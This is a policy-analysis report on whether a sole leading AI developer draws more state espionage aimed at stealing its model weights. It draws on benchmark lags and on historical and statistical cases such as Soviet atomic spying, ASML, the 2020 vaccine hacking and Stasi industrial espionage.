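Anthropic's lead over China lasted at least twice as long as its lead over OpenAI, so when Anthropic stopped being the sole leader in June, a Chinese intelligence service still had almost as much to gain from stealing Mythos 5 as before.

The top developers have been close in general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 on Epoch AI's general index in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The average open-weight gap of four months corresponded to 8 points, so Google's 3-point gap is about six weeks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is about ten weeks ahead of October's joint leaders, but it is weak evidence of how close OpenAI or Google were by then.

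### How a stolen model loses value

Suppose a leading developer finishes a new model, and a state whose own best alternative is L months behind needs t months to steal it and put it to use. The state would have an equally good model after L months anyway, so the theft gives it the use of one for an extra

L − t months

If t is 3 months, a state that is 4 months behind gains 1 month, and a state that is 18 months behind gains 15. The second state's lag is 4.5 times as long, but its gain is 15 times as large.

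The gap in value may be wider still, because a state that is further behind also starts with a larger advantage over its own model. With a lag of 4 months, the stolen model is initially one month better than the state's own, and with a lag of 18 months, it is 15 months better. If this advantage shrinks steadily to zero, its sum over time is (L − t)²/2, which is 0.5 in the first case and 112.5 in the second. By this measure, the theft is worth 225 times as much to the state that is further behind. This probably exaggerates the difference, since a state may do most of what it wants with a stolen model in the first few weeks, but the value of the theft could plausibly grow faster than the lag.

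The measured lags give the following gains for a theft that takes three months:

| Measured by | Follower | Ability | Months behind | Months gained if t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | 4 | 1 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 | 1–4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | 3–4 |

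With lags this short, the theft gains the state either nothing or five months, depending on which measurement is used. The three-month figure is also a guess. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state takes a year and a top-priority one takes several years, so a state that started from scratch on the day a model was finished would gain nothing at any lag in the table. A state that already had access might need only days or weeks.

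When lags are short, a state therefore does better to break in early and stay. It has to choose its targets before it knows who will be ahead, so the sensible choice is every developer that might soon have the best model. This is a problem for the effort claim, because a state could wait for a sole leader to emerge and then concentrate on it if the lead lasted 18 months, but not if it lasted only a few months.

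### What limits the gain

The weights are useful only to a thief with enough computing power to run them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls on chips, so it has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI's estimates support the same conclusion. China's shortage is smaller than its own production implies, because its companies also use smuggled American chips and data centres abroad.

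The shortage of computing power is only a weak limit on hacking. Even if a stolen model cost ten times as much to run as GLM-5.3, a Firefox exploit would cost about $10,000, and a state could make a hundred of them for $1 million. Speeding up AI research takes far more computing power, because the thief needs many copies of the model working at once and more chips to test the copies' ideas. Computing power is therefore the tightest limit on AI research, which Banerjee considers the most valuable use of a stolen model.

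The thief may also lack the know-how to build on the model. Banerjee points out that a thief can learn the architecture from the weights but little else about how the developer made the model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents that the thief can get it to repeat. A thief with only the weights has a model that stays the same while the developer moves on to the next one. But Banerjee thinks a spy who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the methods too, in which case the thief still benefits after the stolen model is out of date.

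Detection also limits the gain, because a developer that discovers the theft will tighten its security, and the state may lose access to every later model. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A state that fears losing access has a reason to wait for a more valuable model and to use whatever it steals sparingly.

Defenders also reduce a stolen model's value for hacking by using the original to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model than in all of 2025. A state that had stolen the model in April would have been looking for flaws that others were already removing, so the model would have been much more useful to it if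 stolen before the partners got access.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

Anthropic argues that a state can deploy a new hacking or autonomous weapons capability within weeks. A few months' lead would then be enough for a serious campaign, and the effects could outlast the lead. A hacker who gets into a power company's network in the first month may still be there after everyone else has an equally good model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI hacking capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a four-month lead would mean twice the capability, and an 18-month lead about 23 times.

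The stronger argument is that a short lead could compound. Anthropic expects this because more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and because AI models increasingly do the research themselves. Suppose the leader's newest model makes its research five times faster, as in Banerjee's example, while a rival four months behind continues at today's pace. In six months, the leader makes what would be 30 months of progress at today's pace and the rival makes six, so the gap grows from four months to 28.

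Suppose the rival steals the model on the first day, catches up, and has only enough chips to double its research speed. After six months it is 18 months behind. The theft has gained it 10 months of progress, but it started only 4 months behind and has fallen further back because it lacks the leader's computing power. If it needs three months to put the stolen model to use, it ends up 24 months behind, and the theft has gained it only 4 months. These figures favor the thief, since they assume that having the weights also puts it level with the leader in research.

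So far, leads have not compounded in this way. Anthropic led in exploit writing in April, but OpenAI caught up by the summer, and by October the two were tied on both Epoch AI's hacking index and its general one. Open-weight models also appear to have been catching up in hacking since 2025, according to AISI's figures. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close because of smuggled chips and distillation, and that the gap would widen without them. AI also may not yet have sped up research enough in these months for compounding to show.

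Other sceptics doubt that control over the best models matters much. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argues that governments should therefore concentrate on securing their systems. The forecast is reasonable for hacking, given how quickly GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview, but it doesn't address the compounding argument, that the early months matter because of what the leader builds during them.

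At the leads measured in 2026, stealing a model would probably give a state a useful few months in hacking but not a decisive advantage, unless AI is already greatly speeding up research inside the leading companies. A theft could be worth more if American policy succeeds. Anthropic wants the US and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off China's access to chips and American models. A theft that took three months would then gain China 9 to 21 months, compared with at most 5 in the table. But the same policy would leave China with fewer chips to run the stolen model, which would limit its use for research much more than for hacking.

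## Historical cases of sole leaders and close rivals

Leads in AI have so far lasted only weeks or months, which is too short to show how foreign states treat a developer that remains the sole leader. Some leads in other technologies have lasted much longer. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. The developers of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 are a useful contrast because several of them were close rivals.

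| Case | How unique the holder was | Known effort by states | Other targets | What the thief gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, 1941–1949 | Sole holder from July 1945; one of several countries working on a bomb before that | A leading priority for Soviet spies in the US from early 1942 | The British bomb project, penetrated earlier | A working bomb design; estimates of time saved run from none to three years |
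| ASML | Only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Past thefts, but no public measure of effort | Suppliers, customers and service providers | Not public |
| COVID-19 vaccine developers, 2020 | Several companies with vaccines in trials | Hackers linked to Russia, China and North Korea | Makers of tests and treatments, and a company that runs trials | Apparently little |

### Soviet spying on the atomic bomb

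When the Soviet Union began collecting atomic secrets, the US was not yet the leader. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that physicists in several countries were following the same line of research (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). A committee of British scientists concluded in July 1941 that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Their report reached Washington that year and Moscow in October.

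The Soviet source was John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister whose committee supervised the British work. In the museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says Cairncross had been a Soviet agent since the mid-1930s. That was before the discovery of nuclear fission, so Britain's lead on the bomb can't have been the reason the Soviet Union recruited him.

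The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but it remained small until the end of the war.

Moscow also ordered spying on American atomic work early. Within months of the British report, it told its New York station that the British, the Americans and the Germans were all rushing to build a uranium bomb, and that this should become a leading priority for spying in the US. Moscow believed the Soviet Union was behind all three countries, but had no sign that any one of them was leading alone. This suggests that being far behind can be reason enough for a state to devote heavy resources to theft, though the Soviet Union also had a special reason to worry in 1942, because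 Germany was one of the three.

The order achieved little for two years. The Soviet state security service, later known as the KGB, tried to approach the American scientists on Moscow's list but had no success with any of them. Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 "barren years" for the KGB in America. The KGB's best information on the American project came from Britain, because the two governments had partly merged their programmes and were exchanging results. American counterintelligence also removed people as soon as it had serious suspicions, without waiting for enough evidence to prosecute. When the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada.

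Then, from 1944, the KGB gained several sources quickly. These were the main Soviet sources inside the American project, including one who worked for the GRU:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came with the British delegation and moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.
- Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, who also passed on the plutonium design, along with methods of enriching uranium.
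- Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The KGB wanted him to move there, but he had money in a holiday resort in New York State and refused.
- David Greenglass, who supplied a sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism.
- George Koval, a GRU agent who worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge.
- Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, whose role historians made public only in 2019.

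Most of these sources came from new opportunities, few of which the Soviet Union had created. Fuchs offered his services in Britain before the British sent him to America. Hall went looking for a Soviet intelligence officer while on leave and had trouble finding one. The US Army drafted Koval and happened to assign him to the project. The KGB also struggled to handle the sources it had. Its courier for Fuchs, Harry Gold, was serving so many other agents that he missed meetings, and the KGB lost touch with Fuchs for months when he moved to Los Alamos. If the KGB had been putting everything into spying on the American bomb project, it would presumably have given its best source there his own courier.

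The US became the only country with the atomic bomb in the summer of 1945, and the clearest Soviet response was to speed up its own bomb project. In May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, had asked for 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people, including miners, were working on it.

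The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Fuchs passed on early American ideas in 1948, and Moscow set up two groups to work on a design, but only one group saw his material. Soviet scientists recommended going ahead in 1949, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced in early 1950 that the US would build a hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway, Stalin signed the decrees to go ahead within weeks.

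Spying on the American bomb may also have intensified after Hiroshima, but the known results don't show it. Koval and Seborer left the project in 1946, and Fuchs stopped meeting his courier in early 1949. Historians can count only successful sources, and a spy service can have fewer of them even when it is trying harder, especially once wartime cooperation has ended and security has tightened. On the available evidence, Soviet success depended more on wartime access than on the size of the American lead, and Soviet effort was already high before there was a sole leader.

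The American monopoly may have helped Soviet intelligence directly by giving some people a motive to spy. Hall explained his spying once in 1944 and again about fifty years later. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on lessons from the period, points out that both explanations were about the balance of power between countries. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggested in 1994 that some of the atomic spies may have wanted to prevent a dangerous imbalance. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) is suspicious of Hall's later account and thinks ego may have played a large part.

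If fear of a monopoly did motivate some spies, a sole leader would face an additional risk from its own staff. Employees who think nobody should hold such a technology alone may offer it to a rival or publish it, without prompting from a foreign state. The contest model omits this risk because it assumes the chance of theft depends only on what the attacker and the defender spend. The risk would be smaller for one of several near-peers, since its employees would have no monopoly to break. But one volunteer with these motives is weak evidence, and most of the atomic spies were communists who might have helped the Soviet Union anyway.

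### What the Soviet Union gained

Spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material from the American project to Moscow. The most valuable part was the implosion design, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Fuchs also explained a problem caused by plutonium's tendency to split spontaneously, which Soviet scientists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that Moscow had received the design from two spies, which made it easier to believe the FBI had not planted it.

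Estimates of the time saved vary:

- Michael Gordin, another historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks it may have been none, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted everything the spies sent. He accepts that the spying saved them a lot of uncertainty.
- The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years.
- Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* puts it at two to three years, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarised the same book more loosely, as "months or even years".

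None of these figures comes from a calculation. Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. The Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so if Holloway is right, the American monopoly would have lasted six to seven years without the spying.

Designing a bomb also takes much less work than producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for it. The spies sent information about production too, but the Soviet Union had to solve most of those problems itself. In August 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and its first plutonium reactor later had to shut down for a year. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. For someone stealing an AI model, the nearest equivalent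 to uranium is chips.

Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers used it as a guide to enriching uranium and as a checklist of problems to solve. It therefore reduced what the Soviets gained from spying, much as open-weight models reduce what a thief gains from stealing AI.

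Spying may have mattered even if it sped up the Soviet bomb by only a few years. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that without the spying, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. The value of getting the bomb sooner therefore depended heavily on what else was happening in those years, which nobody could have known when the spying began.

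### ASML and its suppliers

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print patterns on chips, and no other company sells one. ASML also makes older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which compete with those of Canon and Nikon. It is therefore a sole leader in EUV and has close rivals in DUV, with the same management and defences for both. Comparing how much effort thieves put into each kind of machine would be an unusually good test of the effort claim, but ASML does not publish such a breakdown.

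ASML's *Annual Report 2025* supports the claim in general terms, warning that the company becomes a more likely target as its prominence in the chip industry grows. The warning appears with no count of attacks in a list of risk factors, where companies describe anything that might hurt investors. Prominence is also different from being the only supplier. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and would be an attractive target even if Canon or Nikon also made EUV machines.

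ASML confirms that outsiders or its own employees have stolen intellectual property in the past, and that carelessness or misconduct by insiders has led to breaches. It doesn't name any state as responsible. It knows of no incident in 2025 that had a material effect on the company, but says it may not always know about an incident or how serious it was. ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage* refers to the minister's public accusation that China had tried to steal ASML's technology through cyber espionage. The accusation shows that the Dutch government considers the threat serious, but not how much effort China was making or whether it targeted ASML more than other Dutch companies.

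China has a clear motive to steal ASML's designs. Customers in China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025, but ASML needs an export licence to sell its EUV machines and some of its DUV ones. Where a licence is unavailable, a state's main alternatives are theft and its own research. China's motive therefore depends on the licensing rules as well as ASML's monopoly. If Nikon also made EUV machines and Japan restricted them in the same way, China still couldn't buy one, and a stolen design would be worth about as much to it as it is now. If Nikon could sell them freely, the design would be worth much less.

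ASML's position also exposes the companies around it. ASML reports that cyberattacks on itself and its customers, suppliers and service providers are becoming more frequent and sophisticated. It had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, and many of its partners need access to parts of its computer systems. One supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, is the only source of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, so the sole leader itself depends on a company that nobody can replace. Cyberattacks have already disrupted some suppliers' operations. ASML doesn't say who was responsible, and criminals are as likely as spies to have done it.

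A state that finds ASML too well defended can try thousands of other companies, but it would probably find only part of the technology at each. ASML believes that spreading its knowledge across so many partners makes its work harder to copy but also harder to protect. An AI developer gets less protection from spreading its knowledge, because a data centre that runs its model needs all of the weights. Suppliers that hold only part of its methods may also be useful to a thief.

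There is no public account of what any thief has gained from ASML. A state with a complete set of drawings would still need to make the parts, including the optics, and find engineers who could assemble them. ASML says that such engineers are scarce and that even its own recruits need a long time to learn the work.

### The vaccine developers of 2020

State hackers were interested in COVID-19 vaccines before anyone could know which company would succeed. US prosecutors allege that two Chinese hackers were trying to steal vaccine research from a biotechnology company in Massachusetts by 27 January 2020, according to BusinessWorld's *US accuses two Chinese nationals of hacking spree for COVID-19 data*. Prosecutors say the two men worked for China's Ministry of State Security and also stole for their own profit.

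In July, British, Canadian and American agencies accused a Russian group known as APT29 of similar attacks. The *Advisory* (2020) from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes the group as almost certainly part of Russian intelligence. It had targeted "various organisations" involved in vaccine development in the three countries throughout the year. In November, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) reported that another Russian group and two North Korean groups had attacked seven prominent companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the US. Most of the targets had vaccines in clinical trials, but one ran trials for others and one had developed a COVID-19 test.

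In total, at least five groups linked to three states went after organisations in six countries. Their methods help to explain why the targeting was so spread out. Microsoft describes messages from fake recruiters, emails that claimed to come from the World Health Organization, and thousands or millions of attempts to guess passwords. APT29 used some malware of its own, but UCLA's *Malicious Activity Targeting COVID-19 Research, Vaccine Development* describes how the group got in by scanning for weaknesses and exploiting flaws that were already public. An attacker can use such methods against ten companies with little more effort than attacking nine. In terms of the contest model, the entry cost per target was close to zero, so a state had no need to choose between targets.

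APT29 also seems to have collected access for later use. TechTarget quotes the agencies as writing that the group's broad targeting could give it access to many systems of little immediate value, and that it might store stolen passwords in case those systems "become more relevant". If a state does the same with AI developers, a developer that pulls ahead may see no sudden rise in attempts to break in, because the state already has access.

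The evidence does not establish that the states spread their effort evenly. The agencies and Microsoft counted targets, and a state could have tried passwords at seven companies while a skilled team worked for months on one of them. Microsoft could see only attacks that involved its own products or customers. The public documents also don't show whether any company drew more attention after announcing good trial results, which would have been the closest thing to a test of how states divided their effort.

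The hackers seem to have gained little. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020) reports that officials suggested the Russian attacks had not been hugely successful, and Microsoft's products blocked most of the attacks it reported in November. The Chinese hackers allegedly stole terabytes of data, but their campaign lasted more than ten years and had hundreds of victims. For companies working on COVID-19, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* mentions only that the hackers probed their networks for weaknesses.

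The vaccine case shows that states may try to steal from a company even when it has close rivals, but it doesn't show whether each company was targeted less than a sole developer would have been. The American officials thought Russia wanted to speed up its own vaccine. Research from any of the leading companies might have helped with that, so each additional developer gave Russia another possible target.

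### How far the comparison goes

The two questions that matter most for AI are whether being the sole leader attracts espionage and whether the thief's lag does, and these cases make them hard to separate. The US had the only bomb, and the Soviet Union was also years behind. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and China also has difficulty buying or building one. Either fact could explain the espionage. The Soviet order of early 1942 comes closest to separating the two explanations, because Moscow gave the target high priority when it was far behind but saw no sole leader. That favours the thief's lag as the explanation, but it is one wartime decision by one government.

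The record also depends on which spying was discovered. According to Wellerstein, security officers at Los Alamos opened mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies there. Seborer's role stayed hidden for about 70 years, as The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Historians know about many of the failed Soviet approaches too, because notes from the KGB's archives and decoded Soviet telegrams eventually became public. Nothing similar exists for ASML or the vaccine companies, so the public knows only what defenders noticed and chose to disclose. The atomic case may therefore look like the most intense effort of the three partly because it is the best documented.

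The choice of cases adds another bias. People remember the atomic spies because the bomb was unique and the spying succeeded. A company that led alone in an obscure technology and attracted no spies would never appear in a history of espionage. Three famous cases can show that a sole leader may attract more espionage effort than companies with close rivals, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency takes statistics on many companies, including those that nobody attacked.

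A stolen AI model would also be much easier to use than a bomb design. The Soviet Union had the American design by 1945 but needed four more years to make the plutonium and build a bomb. A state with enough chips could run stolen weights within days. It could also check quickly that they were genuine, whereas Beria could test a bomb design only by building the bomb. In these respects, a thief would probably benefit sooner than the historical cases suggest.

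The atomic bomb case may overstate how long a state would benefit from stealing AI secrets. The 1945 bomb design was still worth copying in 1949, while a four-year-old AI model would be worth almost nothing to a state that wanted to catch up. Bomb designs are more like algorithmic insights than like AI models, since both designs and insights are useful only to someone with the materials and engineers to apply them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spies can easily pass on a simple, abstract idea, but not a good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying.

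Soviet intelligence had a recruiting advantage that few states have today, because communism appealed to educated people worldwide. Less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but several of the spies held important positions. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that nationalism and money will matter more in AI, and notes that private companies have nothing like the government's security clearance system. A state with fewer sympathisers would have to pay, pressure or place more of its sources, so the number it recruited would depend more on its own effort than Soviet recruitment did in the 1940s.

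## Statistical studies of who is spied on

Few studies of espionage compare many targets, and the most detailed one relies on the files of the spies themselves.

### What East German spies took from West German industry

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) studies the technical information that East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, received from informants in the West. The Stasi recorded each item's arrival date, source and subject keywords in a database, which survived the collapse of East Germany by luck. The database holds 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and identifies 2,968 informants, half of whom delivered no more than four items.

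An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), details the method. They used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries, and about two-thirds of the items they could place concerned computers and electronics. For each industry, they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, in both East and West Germany. They looked at how the West's lead changed in the three years after the Stasi received information about an industry. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of East German output (one standard deviation) reduced the lead by about 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms.

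A simple comparison could mislead in two ways. When West German companies invented more, their lead grew and spies had more to take. The Stasi may also have spied harder in industries where East Germany expected to fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore controlled for patent applications and the existing gap, and used two sources of variation in spying that the Stasi probably hadn't planned. One was the informants already in place in 1970, whose positions couldn't reflect later priorities. The other was the loss of productive informants, many of whom had perhaps retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison, but the differences were not statistically significant.

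In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Their main estimate in the 2017 version is equivalent to about 6%. The result also depends on how they measure the flow of information. In the online appendix, they find a significant effect when they divide the number of items by an industry's output, but not when they divide it by the number of workers or use the plain count.

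A rough test using the appendix's data shows no clear sign that the Stasi spied more where the West was further ahead. Across the 16 industries, the correlation between the West's lead and information per worker is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few industries. The correlation is about 0.65 when information is measured per unit of output, but an industry that is far behind produces little per worker, and dividing by a small output makes any flow of information look large.

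The amount of spying on each industry didn't closely match how far behind East Germany was, either. East Germany was about as far behind in woodworking as in electronics, but the Stasi collected 2.4 times as much information per unit of output on electronics. It collected the third-largest number of items on energy and water supply, although East Germany was ahead there by this measure of productivity. The East German leadership had decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, and put significant resources into infiltrating companies such as IBM and Siemens. East Germany's industrial goals seem to explain the Stasi's targets better than its productivity gaps do.

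Spying also helped East Germany more in industries where it was less far behind. The same flow of information narrowed the gap about 12 times as much in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson think East German engineers could make better use of Western technology in industries where the gap was smaller. The same is probably true of algorithmic insights, but not of stolen weights, which a thief can run without being able to build a model.

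These data describe industries, not companies, so they don't show whether a targeted company was the sole leader in its field. The figures for West Germany's chemical industry would be the same whether it had one dominant company or twenty equal ones. One request in the archive suggests that the Stasi's customers did not always need a particular company's secrets. In November 1986, the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The request described the chip, so material from any company that made one would presumably have been acceptable.

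The Stasi's costs also bear on the effort claim. In the 2017 version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the spying was worth about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks in 1988. The head of the foreign intelligence branch later put its annual operating budget at around 13.5 million Deutsche Marks plus 17.5 million East German marks. In the contest model, a state with such returns would spend much more. These figures are rough, and extra spending might have brought in far less per mark than the average. But they suggest that a shortage of well-placed informants limited the Stasi more than money did. If so, a more valuable target might not have drawn much more spying.

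### Which companies suffer cyberattacks

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) mainly studies what happens to listed US companies after an attack. Estimates of which companies suffer attacks are in an earlier version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018). It covers 188 successful attacks on 144 companies between 2005 and 2014, and compares company-years with an attack to 47,310 company-years without one. The average chance of an attack was 0.32% a year.

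They used a probit model, which adds up a company's characteristics into a score, z, and converts it into a probability:

p = Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies their estimates to a company that starts with the average chance, changing one characteristic at a time.

| Change | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32% |
| Ten times the assets | 1.3% |
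| Joins the Fortune 500 list of large US companies | 0.8% |
| Tobin's q (market value relative to the book value of assets) rises by 1 | 0.45% |
| Intangible share of assets rises by 20 percentage points | 0.45% |
| Industry concentration rises by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.4% |
| Belongs to a "unique" industry | 0.8% |

A company that joins the Fortune 500 and has ten times the assets has a 2.7% chance, more than eight times the average. The evidence on valuation and intangible assets is weaker. The estimate for intangible assets narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level in the main model but reached it in others. In a July 2018 revision, Kamiya and colleagues dropped high valuation from their main findings but kept visibility and intangible assets.

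The last two rows of the table describe whole industries, so they don't separate a sole leader from the other companies in its industry. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares of an industry's companies, so it reaches 1 when a single company has the whole market. A small company in a concentrated industry gets the same value as the market leader. An industry counts as "unique" if its companies spend a lot on selling relative to their sales, which is a rough stand-in for products with few substitutes. Two companies with nearly identical products could both belong to a "unique" industry.

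The study is also mostly about criminals rather than states. Kamiya and colleagues did not separate the two, but they included only attacks in which a company lost personal information. In 84% of cases, this included Social Security numbers or financial details such as card numbers, which criminals can sell. Criminals who want such data have no reason to care whether a company has a rival with equally good technology. A state that wants technology would presumably prefer companies that do a lot of research, but research spending had no detectable effect on the chance of an attack.

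The results still matter for any study of AI developers because a frontier developer is typically large, famous and highly valued, with much of its value in intangible assets, whether or not it leads alone. If the sole leader suffered more attacks than a smaller competitor, these characteristics could explain the difference.

### Datasets of state operations

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) focuses on attacks that matter for foreign and security policy, including many by states. Version 1.3 of its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, collected from over 220 public sources and 600 Twitter accounts. The repository now has more than 4,000 incidents, according to *European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC)*, a page by SWP, a German research institute involved in the project.

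Under the codebook, EuRepoC (2023), an incident counts only if it affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the target's systems. A failed attack counts only if the attacker got into the network. Most of the password guessing against vaccine developers that Microsoft blocked in 2020 would therefore not count, even though states put real effort into it.

EuRepoC's staff code incidents by political, legal and technical criteria. These help to show who attacked whom and how, but not whether the victim had close competitors. The dataset also contains only victims, so to test whether sole leaders suffer more attacks, a researcher would have to add similar companies that are not in it, as Kamiya and colleagues did with their sample.

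Recent studies have the same limits. *Understanding Cyber Incident Dynamics in the European Union* (2025) used more than 14,000 incidents to test whether types of attacker and sectors are linked to types of incident. Its chi-square tests compare the number of incidents in each combination with the number expected if there were no link. The study found statistically significant links, but with so many incidents even a weak link can be statistically significant. Links between sectors and types of incident also don't explain why an attacker chose one company in a sector over another.

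*Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, uses EuRepoC to study operations against the EU and draws attention to the cumulative effects of attacks. A count of incidents is a poor guide to harm or effort, since a year's work by 100 people and a weekend's work by one person each count as one incident.

### How detection and disclosure distort the record

An attack on a company enters a public dataset of successful attacks only if it gets in, somebody notices and somebody makes it public. The number of recorded attacks is therefore

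attempts × share that get in × share detected × share disclosed

Companies can differ in how many intrusion attempts they face, stop, detect and disclose. Suppose a sole leader and a less well defended near-peer each face 100 attempts. The leader stops 90 and detects 8 of the 10 that succeed. The near-peer stops 60 and detects 8 of the 40 that succeed. If both disclose everything they detect, each appears in the data eight times, although the near-peer suffered four times as many intrusions.

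Counting failed attempts as well would not solve the problem. If the leader and a near-peer each face 100 attempts, but the leader notices 80 and the near-peer notices 20, the leader seems to attract four times as much effort. Better security lowers a count of successful attacks but can raise a count of all known attempts, and a sole leader may have better security because it has more money. In the data that Kamiya and colleagues used, companies with a risk committee on the board were less likely to appear, though the evidence for this was weak. Perhaps these companies prevented enough additional attacks to outweigh any improvement in detection.

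Disclosure rules also distort the data. By 2009, most US states required companies to tell people when hackers took their personal information. These laws did not require disclosure when hackers took something else, so Kamiya and colleagues left those cases out. A company that lost a chip design to a foreign state could stay silent, and might prefer to, since news of the theft could worry its customers and investors. The researchers checked their source against news reports for 2012 and found that it included all 14 attacks reported. This is good evidence that the source covers public attacks, but it does not measure how many attacks stayed secret.

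A sole leader probably looks more heavily attacked than it is, because its fame leads journalists and security researchers to watch it more closely. But if states make it one of their few top-priority targets, they will use their best people and tools against it, and its defenders will notice a smaller share of the attacks. Public counts could then fall even as the effort rises. Nobody can assume that these two errors cancel out without knowing the size of each.

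Many operations may be missing from the public record. In *Threat Level Index for Advanced Persistent Threats (APT)*, Borrett (2022) took 198 incidents from EuRepoC, dated between 2002 and 2021, that investigators had linked to 19 state-affiliated groups. That is about 10 a year across all 19 groups, whereas RAND thinks that each of the top cyber-capable countries can run more than 100 standard state operations a year. Countries may not use all of this capacity, and other state-affiliated groups exist, but the difference is too large to treat the public record as nearly complete.

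Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* (Schulze, 2022) introduced the EuRepoC dataset with just over 1,400 incidents and noted that the total number of operations is often hard to establish. The dataset had more than doubled by the end of 2024. Some of the added incidents were new attacks, but wider collection probably explains much of the increase.

The Stasi archive avoids the problem of detection because it includes thefts that no one in the West noticed. But it records only what informants delivered, so operations that obtained nothing left no entry. An industry with few entries may have been hard to penetrate rather than unimportant to the Stasi.

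### A comparison that would isolate uniqueness

A good test would follow a company that leads alone until a rival catches up, and compare it with a similar company whose position doesn't change. Let A be the effort against the leader and B the effort against the comparison company, with 1 for the period of sole leadership and 0 for the period after it. The effect of leading alone is then

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

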